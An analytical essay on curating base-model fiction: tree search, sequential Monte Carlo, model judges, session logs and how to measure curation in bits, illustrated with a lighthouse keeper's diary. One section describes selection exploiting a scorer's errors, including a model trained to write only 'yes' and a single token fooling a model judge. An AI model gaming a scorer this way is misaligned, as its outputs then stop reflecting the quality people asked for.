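
```
3 April. Wind W. [...]
 ├─ A  0.9  Tender at noon. Oil and two letters.
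 ├─ B  0.6  A light on the reef at two. No boat there.
 ├─ C  0.4  How heavily the solitude weighs upon my soul tonight!
 └─ D  0.1  Telephoned the harbour about the oil.
```

The simplest procedure, best-of-N, keeps A and samples four continuations of it, like a curator who prunes at every step.

A tree search keeps several branches open. Beam search, a basic version, might keep A and B, sample two continuations of each, and keep the best two of the four results. If the keeper finds a fishing boat on the reef in one continuation of B, that text may score higher than both continuations of A, even if A scored higher than B.

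Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort less evenly. It starts from the root again and again, and at each node moves to the child u with the highest value of

UCB(u) = W(u)/N(u) + c √(2 ln N(parent) / N(u))

Here N counts visits, W(u) is the total score from those visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours less-visited branches. At the end of the path, the program adds a segment, scores the result, and adds that score to W for every node it passed through. Suppose the search has visited A six times, B and C twice each and D once, and each branch's average is still its first score. With c = 0.5, the formula gives 1.35 for A and 1.37 for B, so the program visits B next.

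MiniHF's tree search, Weave, uses a scorer to choose branches. The scorer can process only a limited length of text, so Weave estimates the value of longer branches, for example by averaging, and passes the estimates back up the tree. Pressman's documentation includes no test of how much this improves the writing.

### Copying and discarding parallel texts

Sequential Monte Carlo develops several texts side by side. After each segment, it copies some of them and discards others at random, with the odds set by their scores:

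```
make N copies of the opening
repeat until the diaries are long enough:
    for each copy i:
        sample one segment from the base model and append it
        w[i] = the scorer's number for that segment
    draw N texts at random from the current ones, with replacement,
        giving text i the probability w[i] / (w[1] + ... + w[N])
    continue with the N texts drawn
```

The four scores above add up to 2.0, so each draw picks A 45% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 5%. A typical result is two copies of A and one each of B and C. The two copies of A then receive different next entries. Because the draws are random, A disappears about 9% of the time, and D survives about 19% of the time.

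To avoid needless losses, a program can redraw only when the weights become very uneven. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a standard measure of this, the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 2.0² / 1.34 ≈ 3

The four texts are therefore equivalent to about three equally weighted ones. A program that redraws only when this number falls below two would keep all four and carry their weights into the next round.

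Copying also reduces variety over a long diary. Even if every text had the same score, redrawing four texts each round would leave all four descended from a single earlier text after about six rounds on average, and they would share all of that text's entries. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) avoid exact duplicates by continuing each text in several ways and then keeping N different results. They also store the model's calculations for shared beginnings, much as Loom stores shared text, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of beam search.

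### Why filtering each step changes the mix of diaries

Lew and colleagues had a LLaMA model continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. A filter that blocked only tokens that would immediately break the rule got stuck at "mortg", which is short enough but can't be completed as a word within the limit. Their method produced complete sentences because it gave less weight to texts that reached such dead ends.

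Filtering also changes the mix of finished diaries, as it did when one of three entries had to mention the tender. Suppose the model writes A or B, each half the time, and the curator accepts both. The next entry is acceptable 80% of the time after A but only 20% of the time after B, because after B the diary usually turns into a ghost story. A curator who resamples that entry until it passes will eventually succeed either way, so half of the finished diaries will contain B, the light on the reef. But if the model wrote whole diaries unaided, 40% would contain A and pass and 10% would contain B and pass, so only one in five acceptable diaries would contain the light.

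Sequential Monte Carlo can correct this afterwards. With 100 parallel texts, about 40 of the 50 with A and 10 of the 50 with B would pass, and redrawing from these survivors gives the right mix. With only four texts, there is a 6% chance that all of them fail. If the scorer can judge only complete diaries, the program gets no guidance until the end, a problem that *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) describes.

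Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, add a forecast. Their target gives each complete text s a probability proportional to

p₀(s) × φ(s)

where p₀ is the base model's probability and φ is the score for the whole text. For an unfinished text x, the ideal forecast, called a twist, is

ψ(x) = Σ_rest p₀(rest | x) × φ(x, rest)

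ψ is the average final score over all the ways the model might continue. In the example, ψ is 0.8 after A, 0.2 after B and 0.5 before either is added. If the base model proposes the segments, each text's weight is its new ψ divided by its old one, which gives 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be drawn, even though the model hasn't yet written what follows.

Nobody can add up every possible continuation, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to estimate ψ. The last step uses the real score, so with enough parallel texts the final mix will be right even if the estimates are poor. Always taking the branch with the highest ψ would not produce this mix, because it would choose A every time and no diary would contain the light. That may not matter to someone who wants one steady diary, but the result shows little about the range of acceptable diaries the model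 can write.

### Tests on short texts

In a small 2023 demonstration, Lew and colleagues generated single sentences that had to be likely under two different prompts, with ten runs for each setting. Using both prompts to propose tokens worked better than using one and correcting for the other afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues ran more thorough tests on small models. In one, they tried to generate toxic stories with a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Toxic stories were so rare that plain rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of samples. Sequential Monte Carlo with trained twists came close to the exact target distribution, and it needed far fewer parallel texts when the twists also guided the choice of each token.

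The twists outperformed other methods in some comparisons but not all. The researchers measured how far each method's output was from the target using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For one-star product reviews, token choice guided by the twists scored 0.55, compared with 1.04 for PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. When the model had to write 15 tokens leading into a fixed ending, the twists scored 23.9, worse than PPO at 19.4 and another training method at 13.3.

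These texts were at most a few sentences long. More recent work includes *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies yes-or-no rules that a program can check exactly. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses a general reward without training twists. A keeper's voice over 500 entries is a much harder target, because there is no exact test for it and the program has to forecast much further ahead.

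### Searches over longer stories

The story-writing systems mostly search over plots. *COS(M+O)S* (Materzok, 2025) used Monte Carlo tree search to build plots of 32 bullet points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A scorer trained to separate good stories from bad ones scored plots only once they were half written. In a small test, 67% to 77% of participants preferred the search's highest-rated plots to its lowest-rated ones. GPT-4o rated the best plots 0.59 standard deviations above those the Llama model wrote in a single pass, and about level with a 70-billion-parameter model's. The study used only 18 story prompts, and Materzok calls the absolute quality modest.

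In *BiT-MCTS*, Li, Zhang and Wan (2026) produced much longer fiction. Their program writes the climax first, then searches forward for its consequences and finally backward for the events that led to it. A language model scores each partial outline for qualities such as consistency and character development. A chat model then turns the finished outline into prose in three parts. The stories averaged about 8,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3, 25,000 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 59,000 with GPT-5-mini.

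For each of 40 themes, another model picked the best of four stories on ten qualities. The outline search won 45% to 59% of these choices, depending on the model that wrote the stories, compared with 1% to 11% for asking the model directly. An adapted version of *Narrative Studio* (2025), a tree search that generates story fragments without an outline and so works more like Loom, won 12% to 27%.

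Length may explain some of the advantage. With GPT-5-mini, the outline search's stories were nearly four times as long as the next longest, and model judges can favour longer texts. With DeepSeek-V3, another system won more often on overall quality. The paper also reports gains in human judgements, from eight expert annotators who assessed 60 stories. But these results don't show that automatic search can keep a base-model character consistent, because a story can follow its outline, with the shipwreck in the right place, while the keeper's voice changes completely.

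### How selection exploits a scorer's errors

A scorer's errors matter more when it has more branches to choose from. Suppose it would wrongly give a perfect score to one segment in 1,000. An uncurated diary of 500 segments would contain 0.5 such segments on average. Taking the highest-scoring of five branches at each step raises this to about 2.5, and taking the highest-scoring of 20 raises it to about ten.

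More ordinary scoring errors reduce the quality gained by selecting branches. If true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, choosing the highest-scoring of 20 branches raises quality by 1.32 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.87 for a perfect scorer.

Materzok's scorer provides an example of how such errors might arise. Part of it rewards moderate surprise, using the formula

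I = exp(−(S − 4)² / (2 × 0.6²))

where S is a token's surprisal in bits. The reward peaks at 4 bits, or a probability of one in 16. In the keeper's "Before bed I checked the", "glass" at 28% has 1.8 bits and "radio" at 2% has 5.6. The formula therefore gives "radio" about 16 times the reward of "glass". Other parts of the scorer, such as its measure of coherence, might outweigh this, but a search that tries hundreds of branches is likely to find some where they don't.

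Pressman ran into a related problem when he used MiniHF's yes-or-no scorer to train a model. If the training went on too long, the model ended up writing only "yes". Choosing among branches leaves the base model unchanged, so it can't collapse in this way, but a branch that happens to fool the scorer will still win. *PersonaEval* (2025) cites a finding that a single token can fool a model judge.

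### How far model judges agree with readers

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a model judge with human readers on 100 stories by people and 100 by AI. Readers gave the two groups similar marks for creativity, averaging 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. Because the AI stories all got the same mark, using it to choose the best of 20 would be no better than choosing at random.

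On the human stories, where the judge's marks varied more, their rank correlation with readers' marks was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration. Elaboration was also the quality most closely tied to the judge's marks for creativity, so a search guided by this judge might well make the terse keeper wordy.

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) finds that automated judges agree well with humans when ranking story generators, but only moderately or weakly when rating individual stories. Choosing a branch is closer to rating individual stories, and probably harder, since sibling branches come from the same model and the same opening.

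The results for character consistency vary more. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a Claude judge agreed with the human majority in 90% to 100% of comparisons on the character measures. Each comparison was between different models, or between a model before and after extra training, so the differences may have been easy to see. In *CPO* (2025), the best judge matched the five annotators on 73.9% of the role-play dialogues where they were unanimous, and judges did worse where the annotators disagreed.

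Human judgments aren't always a firm standard either. In *ArcANE* (2026), three annotators decided whether a judge's verdicts on staying in character were plausible. They agreed 72.4% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.07. Kappa can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same, so the low score doesn't mean they were guessing. The annotators also gave their own scores, but only after seeing the judge's, which probably made the two sets more alike.

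*ANIMASK* (2026) sets a sensible test, in which a judge passes if it agrees with the human majority at least as well as the humans agree with one another. Two other judges come close to this standard. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose own scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time.

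A Loom user could run a similar test on an existing tree, since it still contains the rejected branches. The scorer would rank the siblings at each node with the curator's choice hidden. With five siblings, a random pick would match that choice 20% of the time. The curator should also repeat some of the choices a few weeks later, because a scorer can't be expected to match the curator's original choices more often than the curator does on the second attempt.

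## How to count curation

Testing a scorer against a curator's choices, or supporting a claim about how heavily someone curated a text, requires a record of those choices. Janus's note to *Language Ex Machina* mentions "occasional small interventions and edits", which could mean one edit per page or one every ten pages. A reader with a log of the session could count the interventions and edits, as well as the continuations that Janus rejected.

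### What a session log has to record

For each step, the log needs every sample the curator saw, the choice, any edits, the segment length, the sampling settings and the time. One step in the lighthouse keeper's diary might look like this:

```
step 12, continuing from 15 March
settings     model name, T = 1, no tokens excluded, 25-token segments
21:04:10     shown         A  16 March. Wind W, light. Cleaned the glass. [...]
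                           B  16 March. Telephoned the harbour. [...]
                           C  16 March. Wind NW. Mended the gallery rail. [...]
21:04:41     acceptable    A, C
21:04:43     chosen        A
21:05:02     typed         "Tender came at noon"
```

The line marked "acceptable" takes the curator a few extra seconds to write, but without it nobody could tell whether C failed the standard or was only second best.

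A Loom tree already contains part of this record, since it keeps the rejected branches and the path the curator followed. It doesn't show which branches the curator read before choosing, but the time taken for each choice helps to estimate this. Reading five branches of 75 words takes a minute and a half at 250 words a minute, so a choice made after three seconds is weak evidence about the quality of the other four.

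Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) provide a good model for such a log in *CoAuthor*. They recorded people writing with GPT-3 and stored each event, such as typing a letter or asking for suggestions, with its time and a snapshot of the text, so that other researchers could replay the sessions. *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), a later analysis of the same data, counts 17 pieces of information for each event. Lee and colleagues' software also merged runs of similar events into blocks, so typing "a" and then "b" became one insertion of "ab".

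Their program requested five suggestions at a time but removed duplicates, empty results and swear words before the writer saw anything. A log should keep these samples and mark them as hidden, because the program rejected them before the curator could judge them.

### Four measures

With a log like this, a reader can work out four figures, each per 1,000 tokens of kept text:

- Rejected samples: the number of samples the curator turned down.
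- Discarded tokens: the total length of the text that the curator threw away.
- Bits of selection: how far the curator's choices moved the text from what the model would have written unaided.
- Intervention frequency: the number of times the curator wrote, changed or deleted text.

Suppose a curator keeps ten segments of 100 tokens, each chosen from five branches, and makes one small edit. That comes to 40 rejected samples, 4,000 discarded tokens and one intervention per 1,000 tokens kept. The number of bits of selection depends on how the curator chose among the branches.

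Some counting rules need to be settled in advance. A run of typing in one place can count as one intervention, as in Lee and colleagues' blocks, but the log should also give the number of words typed, because otherwise a new page counts the same as a new comma. If the curator writes ten entries after the tender's visit and then backtracks to before it, those entries are discarded text, although each one passed at the time. It makes sense to report them separately from samples that the curator rejected on first reading. Side branches that the curator developed for their own sake, like many of those in Janus's 10,000-page tree, shouldn't count as rejected.

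### From rejected samples to bits

Suppose the curator accepts only segments that belong to some set S, such as terse entries that fit 1890, and the model produces such a segment with probability p. Rejecting everything else leaves the accepted segments in the same proportions as before, but scales up their probabilities so that they add up to one. A segment x in S that had probability P(x) now has probability Q(x) = P(x)/p. The KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, is then

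D(Q‖P) = Σ_x Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/P(x)] = log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p

If a sampled segment is acceptable with probability p, selecting one takes log₂(1/p) bits of curation. That is 0.32 bits at p = 0.8, one bit at p = 0.5, and about ten bits at p = 0.001. Finding an acceptable segment takes 1/p samples on average, so each extra bit doubles the expected number of samples. The bits for successive segments add up because their probabilities multiply.

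Counting rejected samples gives hard moments much more weight than counting bits does. In the earlier example of a diary with 49 ordinary entries at p = 0.9 and one shipwreck at p = 0.02, the ordinary entries account for 7.4 bits in total and the shipwreck for 5.6. On average, the curator rejects five or six samples for all the ordinary entries together and 49 for the shipwreck. The shipwreck therefore accounts for 43% of the bits and 90% of the rejected samples.

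Estimating p from the totals is therefore risky. A typical log of that diary would contain 50 accepted segments out of about 104 samples, or 48%. Using p = 0.48 for every entry gives 53 bits, four times the true figure of 13.

For a curator who samples until a segment passes, there is a better method that works even when p changes from one entry to the next. If the n-th sample is the first to pass, the estimated cost in bits is

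b = [1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)] / ln 2

and it is zero if the first sample passes. The term 1/j appears only if the first j samples all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^j. The average of the sum in brackets is therefore Σ_j (1 − p)^j / j, which equals −ln p, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. A segment accepted on the fourth draw counts as 2.6 bits. The estimate for any single entry is very rough, but over a long diary the errors largely cancel.

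### Choosing the best of several branches

Many curators read all N branches and take the one they like best, rather than stopping at the first acceptable one, so there may be no fixed standard and no single p. We can still say how much their choices could have changed the text.

The curator can choose a segment only if it appears among the N samples, which has probability at most N × P(x). Curation therefore can't make any segment more than N times as likely, which limits the divergence to log₂ N bits. For five branches, the limit is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, which is also the most information that one choice among five options can convey.

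The two quantities can differ below that limit. If a curator picks a branch uniformly at random, recording the choice takes 2.32 bits, but the divergence is zero because the text is no different, on average, from what the model would have written alone.

There is a lower ceiling for a curator who ranks all possible segments in a fixed order and always takes the highest-ranked sample. Let u be the share of the model's segments that rank below a given one. For a single random sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N has probability density N u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 samples must all rank lower. The divergence is

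D = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln[N u^(N−1)] du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

in nats, which are units of 1.44 bits. For N = 5 this gives 0.81 nats, or about 1.17 bits. Raising N to 20 gives only 2.95 bits.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same expression as an upper bound. The calculation assumes that no two segments tie, but a real model can write the same segment more than once, and choosing between identical segments changes nothing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a bound that accounts for repeats. It starts from the chance that segment x appears at least once among the samples, and limits x's contribution to

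log₂ { [1 − (1 − P(x))^N] / P(x) }

If the keeper's diary is stuck and the model writes exactly "No sail." half the time, choosing the best of five can make that entry at most 1.94 times as likely, which is 0.95 bits. For very rare segments, this formula approaches log₂ N, which is about (N − 1)/N nats too high.

In the example with ten steps and five branches, a curator who always takes the best branch by a fixed ranking contributes at most 11.7 bits. A curator who instead takes the first acceptable branch contributes about 3.2 bits if p is 0.8. The maximum for any method of choosing is 23.2 bits. All three figures are compatible with 40 rejected samples and 4,000 discarded tokens.

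### The cost of typed words

Typing words into the text has the same effect as rejecting every continuation that doesn't begin with them. The cost is therefore the surprisal of those words under the model:

cost = −Σ_i log₂ P(token_i | text before it)

Suppose the curator types "Tender came at noon" and the model gives these four tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.020, so typing the phrase counts as 5.6 bits. Without typing, the curator would need about 49 draws on average to get it.

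The first word accounts for 4.3 of the 5.6 bits. If the curator typed only "Tender", the model would finish the phrase the same way 40% of the time. This helps explain why Janus could steer with half a sentence or a single word.

Surprisal can exaggerate what an insertion adds to the story. The curator may not have cared about the exact words, and the model might have brought the tender to the lighthouse in some other wording. If all the suitable wordings together had a probability of 20%, the event itself had a surprisal of only 2.3 bits. A misspelling that the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 has a surprisal of 13 bits but adds nothing to the story.

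The result also depends on the sampling settings. After the keeper's "Before bed I checked the", the word "radio" has a probability of 2% at a temperature of 1, so typing it counts as 5.6 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, it counts as 10.5 bits. If the program excludes the least likely tokens, as Yang and colleagues did, and "radio" is one of them, it counts as infinitely many bits. The simplest solution is to score typed words at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, and to say so when reporting the total.

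Cutting off the end of a segment adds no new words, so the deleted part counts as discarded tokens. If the curator replaces a word in the middle and keeps the rest of the segment, the count should include the surprisal of the new word and any drop in the probability of the text after it.

### Why segment length matters

Suppose that a segment fails if it contains a single slip, and that a slip is equally likely at every token. If 80% of 100-token segments pass, then 25-token segments pass with probability 0.8^(1/4), or about 95%. The model and the standard are the same, but some of the measures change, as these figures per 1,000 kept tokens show:

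| Segment length | Acceptance probability | Rejected samples | Discarded tokens | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.946 | 2.3 | 57 | 3.22 |
| 100 tokens | 0.8 | 2.5 | 250 | 3.22 |
| 500 tokens | 0.328 | 4.1 | 2,052 | 3.22 |

With longer segments, the curator throws away more good text along with each slip. Two curators using the same model might discard 57 and 250 tokens only because of a program setting, such as the segment length in textile, and somebody comparing those counts might wrongly conclude that the first had a much better model. The number of bits is the same for both because the chance that all 1,000 tokens are free of slips doesn't depend on how the curator divides them up.

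Real curators probably don't apply exactly the same standard at every segment length. The knocking at the gallery door might seem harmless in a 25-token segment, while a 500-token segment would also show the ghost that follows. The maximum rate also depends on segment length. With five branches at every step, it is 93 bits per 1,000 tokens for 25-token segments and 23 bits for 100-token segments, because the curator makes four times as many choices with the shorter segments. Any published rate should therefore come with the segment length and the number of branches.

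### Two early sets of logs

Lee and colleagues recruited 63 writers online and paid them $2.50 a session. Over 1,445 sessions, the writers produced 830 stories and 615 essays. They had to write for at least ten minutes and use the system, which offered up to five suggested sentences when they pressed tab. The model was davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with no extra training.

The average session produced 418 words and included 11.8 requests for suggestions. The writers wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves. The average acceptance rate was 72.3%, which seems to be the share of requests in which the writer took one of the suggestions. If every request produced five suggestions, the writers took about 14% of all suggestions.

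Neither figure is the acceptance probability p. If the five suggestions were independent and the writers took one whenever at least one was acceptable, then

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.723

which gives p = 0.23. If the suggestions were so similar that they always passed or failed together, p would be 0.72. The truth may lie between these values, and it probably varied a good deal, since the researchers used temperatures from 0.2 to 0.9. Writers could also dismiss suggestions just by continuing to type, which they might do because they had thought of something better.

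The rejection rate also depends on the denominator. If a token averages 0.75 words and each request returned five suggestions, the writers turned down about 90 suggestions per 1,000 tokens of finished text, or about 330 per 1,000 tokens that GPT-3 contributed to it. In Loom, where the model writes nearly everything, the two rates would be almost equal.

To measure how evenly a writer and the model shared the work, Lee and colleagues used the formula

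equality = 1 − |H − M| / (H + M)

where H is the number of times the writer inserted text and M is the number of suggestions they accepted. The result is 1 if the two numbers are equal, and 0 if only one of the two contributed. One writer averaged about 0.45 and another less than 0.1. The writing prompt made less difference. For stories, the average was 0.30 with the more random settings and 0.29 with the less random ones, while for essays it was 0.29 and 0.22. Much of the variation in this measure therefore came from the person using the model.

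Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *STORIUM*, studied edits instead of choices. STORIUM is a website where people write stories together, with each player responsible for a character. Players could ask a model for the next passage, change it as they liked and publish the result. The researchers then measured how much of the generated passage X survived in the published passage Y:

USER(X, Y) = |match(X, Y)| / |X|

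The match includes only unbroken runs of text with at least one word that isn't very common, so a stray "the" doesn't count as kept. The players kept an average of 15.6% when the model sampled from its 40 most likely tokens, and 9.9% when it sampled from the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. If those averages applied to the text as a whole, the players deleted about 5,400 tokens for every 1,000 they kept with the first setting and 9,100 with the second. Each figure comes from about 175 edited passages.

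Players tended to keep more of a passage if they had rated it as relevant to their story. With the first setting, the correlation between rating and amount kept was 0.51 for relevance and only 0.13 for fluency. A well-written passage could still be useless to someone who had already planned the scene. Some players published stories made only of unedited generated text. Akoury and colleagues left those games out of their experiments, so the share of surviving text they reported was probably lower than the share for all players.

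Akoury and colleagues used the medium-sized version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, and trained it further on STORIUM stories, so it wasn't a plain base model. Both studies used very old models and are now useful mainly as examples of method. They provide little evidence about long texts, because Lee and colleagues' sessions produced about a page and a half each, and Akoury and colleagues scored one passage at a time.

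### How much of a text comes from its author

A curator can make an entire diary in Loom without typing anything after the opening entries. They wrote almost none of the words, but they may have made hundreds of choices. *Endless Forms Most Similar* (Kreminski, 2025) argues that a writer who produces 1,500 words unaided makes roughly 1,500 decisions or more, so the length of a text used to be a fair guide to how much its author had decided. When somebody asks a model for a story about a cat pirate, they make a handful of decisions and the model supplies the rest, which Kreminski calls the "dearth of the author".

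The argument treats the model and the prompt as two strings of bits. The model is the same for every user, so two stories can differ only through the prompt and the random draws. If many people send similar short prompts, most of their stories' content must come from the model, and the stories will tend to share characters and plots. Kreminski largely sets the random draws aside because each run uses a similar amount of randomness. They matter more in Loom, where the curator chooses between the results of different draws.

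Kreminski doesn't measure any of this in bits, but a rough calculation is possible. Yang and colleagues found an average branching factor of 4.05 for stories written by one base model, or about 2 bits of randomness per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that makes about 2,000 bits. A curator who chooses among five branches every 100 tokens contributes at most 23 bits over the same length, just over 1% of the total. Typing "Tender came at noon" adds another 5.6 bits.

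The curator may still be responsible for more than 1% of the story, because bits measure how far a choice narrows down the possible texts, not how much a reader would care about it. If the model gives equal probability to Tom drowning and surviving, choosing between them takes one bit. Choosing between "barque" and "schooner" may also take one bit. A curator who uses their few bits on the plot can therefore have a large influence on the story.

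Ideas that move between the model and the writer are harder to count. In Lee and colleagues' stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers used 20% of those names again in their own sentences. In one story, GPT-3 introduced a Dr. John, and the writer built a plot around replacing him while he was on holiday. A writer can also borrow from a suggestion they dismissed. All of that later text is counted as the writer's in a word count, and would be in an intervention count too.

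In *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, Srivastava (2025) proposes recording such relationships in "hybrid authorship graphs", which connect people, models and texts. A session log would provide much of the material for such a graph, but the finished text would not. Kreminski illustrates this with a picture that took many attempts. The final image is about the same size as the first, so its size doesn't indicate what choices were made in between. Similarly, a diary entry that took 50 samples can be about as long as one the curator accepted at once.

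Writers' sense of authorship doesn't follow these measures closely either. In Lee and colleagues' survey, writers' feeling that a text was their own correlated at 0.3 with the share of words they had written, and at only 0.1 with a rough count of their edits.

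## What curation rates reveal about a base model's stability

A curation rate measures how often a new segment passes when every segment before it has already passed. This is slightly different from stability, which is how long a model's characters would last if nobody intervened. So if a curator keeps nine out of ten samples from one base model and only one in three from another, the first model is not necessarily more stable.

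### When the inference works

The two quantities have an exact connection for a curator who always takes the first acceptable branch. If every first draw passes, the curator has changed nothing, and the diary is an ordinary rollout. The share of curated diaries that need no rejections therefore equals the share of uncurated diaries that stay acceptable throughout. If p_i is the acceptance probability of segment i, given everything the curator has kept so far, then

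P(k uncurated segments all pass) = E[p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k]

where E is the average over many curated diaries. If curation takes B bits on average, this chance is at least 2^(−B). The diary with 49 ordinary entries and one difficult shipwreck took about 13 bits, and about one uncurated attempt in 8,700 would pass from beginning to end.

A log of the curator's choices can indicate how stable a base model is only if the curator rejects segments solely for breaking character, keeps to the same standard, and never edits the text or goes back to an earlier point. Comparing two models also requires the same opening text, segment length and sampling settings. Few sessions in Loom are likely to meet all these conditions.

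Even an ideal log doesn't show whether the model would have recovered from a branch the curator rejected. For example, a curator who rejects a branch in which the lighthouse keeper hears knocking never finds out whether the story would have explained it as the shutter.

### What the curator counts as a failure

Suppose the keeper stays in character in 90% of a model's segments. A curator who rejects only character breaks needs an average of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 draws per accepted segment. A second curator also rejects dull writing, which affects 60% of the in-character segments. This curator accepts 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of segments and needs an average of 1 / 0.36 = 2.78 draws per accepted segment.

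The second curator rejects 16 times as many samples as the first, although both use the same model. If acceptance rates measured stability, the keeper would have an even chance of lasting 6.6 segments according to the first curator's rate, but 0.7 according to the second's.

The curator's standard can even reverse which of two models looks more stable. A lively model might break character in 20% of segments and be dull in 20% of the rest, while a steady one breaks character in only 5% but is dull in 60% of the rest. A curator who wants good prose would need an average of 1.56 draws per segment from the lively model and 2.63 from the steady one. The steadier model needs more curation because more of its segments are dull. In the extreme case, a keeper who writes "Oil low" every day for a year stays in character, but the same curator would reject nearly all of the entries.

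### Other influences on the rate

A curator who reads five branches and keeps the best one rejects 80% of samples however good the model is, because the procedure fixes the rate. The number of samples drawn per segment is also comparable only when the segments are the same length.

Curation rates also depend on sampling settings. In the STORIUM experiment, Akoury and colleagues used the same trained model with two rules for excluding unlikely tokens, and players kept more of the text generated under one rule than under the other. Even the format of the model's weights can affect the output. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary 16-bit weights with a compressed 4-bit version, which many people use to fit a model onto a home computer. With the compressed weights, the entropy of the predictions fell further and varied more,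 which makes repetitive text more likely.

The task also changes the rate. Lee and colleagues found that writers accepted a suggestion in 75.7% of requests when writing stories and 67.6% when writing essays. Both tasks used GPT-3, with slightly different sampling settings.

Practice can also make a model look better. In *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021), skilled writers found a rewriting model more effective than other writers did, because they gave it longer sentences for context and asked it to rewrite shorter parts. A Loom user may learn which openings work and where to branch. Janus also reused passages from old sessions as prompts, so each new text could start from a larger stock of material that had already worked. If somebody tries an old model in January and a new one in June, some of the fall in rejections may come from five months of practice.

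The curated text is harder to account for, because it changes the probability the curator is trying to measure. Suppose two models each write a 50-segment diary. The first model's acceptance probability is 0.6 for the first five segments and 0.9 once the diarist's voice has settled, while the second's is 0.8 throughout. The diary takes about 58 draws with the first model and 63 with the second, so the first seems slightly more stable. But without a curator, only 8% of the first model's diaries would get through the first five segments, compared with 33% of the second's. The first model does better only after a good start, which the curator has been providing.

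### The upgrade that Janus thought had happened

When Janus began using a custom interface for AI Dungeon in 2020, the stories seemed to improve abruptly. In *Cyborgism*, Janus calls this an "alarming phase shift". Isolated moments of insight turned into long chains, and the writing became consistently profound and beautiful instead of merely strange. At times Janus was almost convinced the company had switched to a more powerful model, or that the model was learning from the sessions. Janus says neither was true but doesn't explain how this became clear.

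However, the interface had changed and now displayed up to a dozen completions at once. An ordinary player saw only the current branch, as *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* points out, and would have needed about three minutes of retries to see that many completions.

An unchanged model could produce such a jump if the player looked at more completions. Suppose one completion in five contains a real insight. A player who looks at three completions at each step has a 49% chance of finding one, and a 2.8% chance of finding one at each of five steps in a row. With twelve completions per step, these chances rise to 93% and 70%, so chains of insight that used to be rare would become common.

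This calculation leaves out how the kept passages influenced later ones, which probably helped. Janus also had a month or two of practice by then, and was choosing passages about questions Janus already cared about, so naturally the stories increasingly explored those questions, including how the machine worked. The account doesn't separate these causes, and nobody counted insights before and after the change.

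Players could also notice a real upgrade, according to AI Dungeon's developer, Nick Walton, who told Publishers Weekly (2020) that users could tell "very clearly" when the company moved them to GPT-3. Walton had a product to sell, and this wasn't a blind test. But if the players kept the same interface and habits, their impression is better evidence about the model than Janus's, because less had changed besides the model.

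The same problem affects anyone who judges a model from curated text. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of twelve completions is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. A reader who sees only the best completion can't tell whether it came from twelve attempts by an average model or one attempt by a much better one. Publishing the rejected completions would help, though it wouldn't show how the model behaves when nobody selects among its completions.

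### Releasing the text

The most direct way to find out is to stop curating and see what happens. A release test could work like this:

1. A curator develops the keeper's diary to a checkpoint, such as the 20th segment, using the methods they would normally use.
2. The curator stops. A program samples 100 continuations of ten segments each, with the same settings, and keeps all of them.
3. Raters read the continuations in random order. They have a list of the keeper's features but don't know which model wrote the text or what result the researchers expect.
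4. For each continuation, the raters record the first segment in which the keeper has drifted, and whether he later recovers.

With 75-word segments, the full set comes to 75,000 words, or five hours of reading for each rater. Stopping at the first drift might halve the reading time, but then the raters would learn nothing about recovery.

If the acceptance probability was 0.8 during curation and stays there, the median survival time is

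ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1 segments

The prediction to test is that about 51% of the continuations will still be in character after three segments and 41% after four. With 100-token segments, half would have drifted out of character within about 310 tokens, less than a page.

The average alone doesn't settle how the rest of the curve should look. Suppose the researchers release diaries from many checkpoints, and that p is 0.95 at half of them and 0.65 at the other half. The average is still 0.8, but many more continuations last a long time:

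| Segments after release | p = 0.8 at every checkpoint | p = 0.95 at half, 0.65 at half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 57% |
| 5 | 33% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 31% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |

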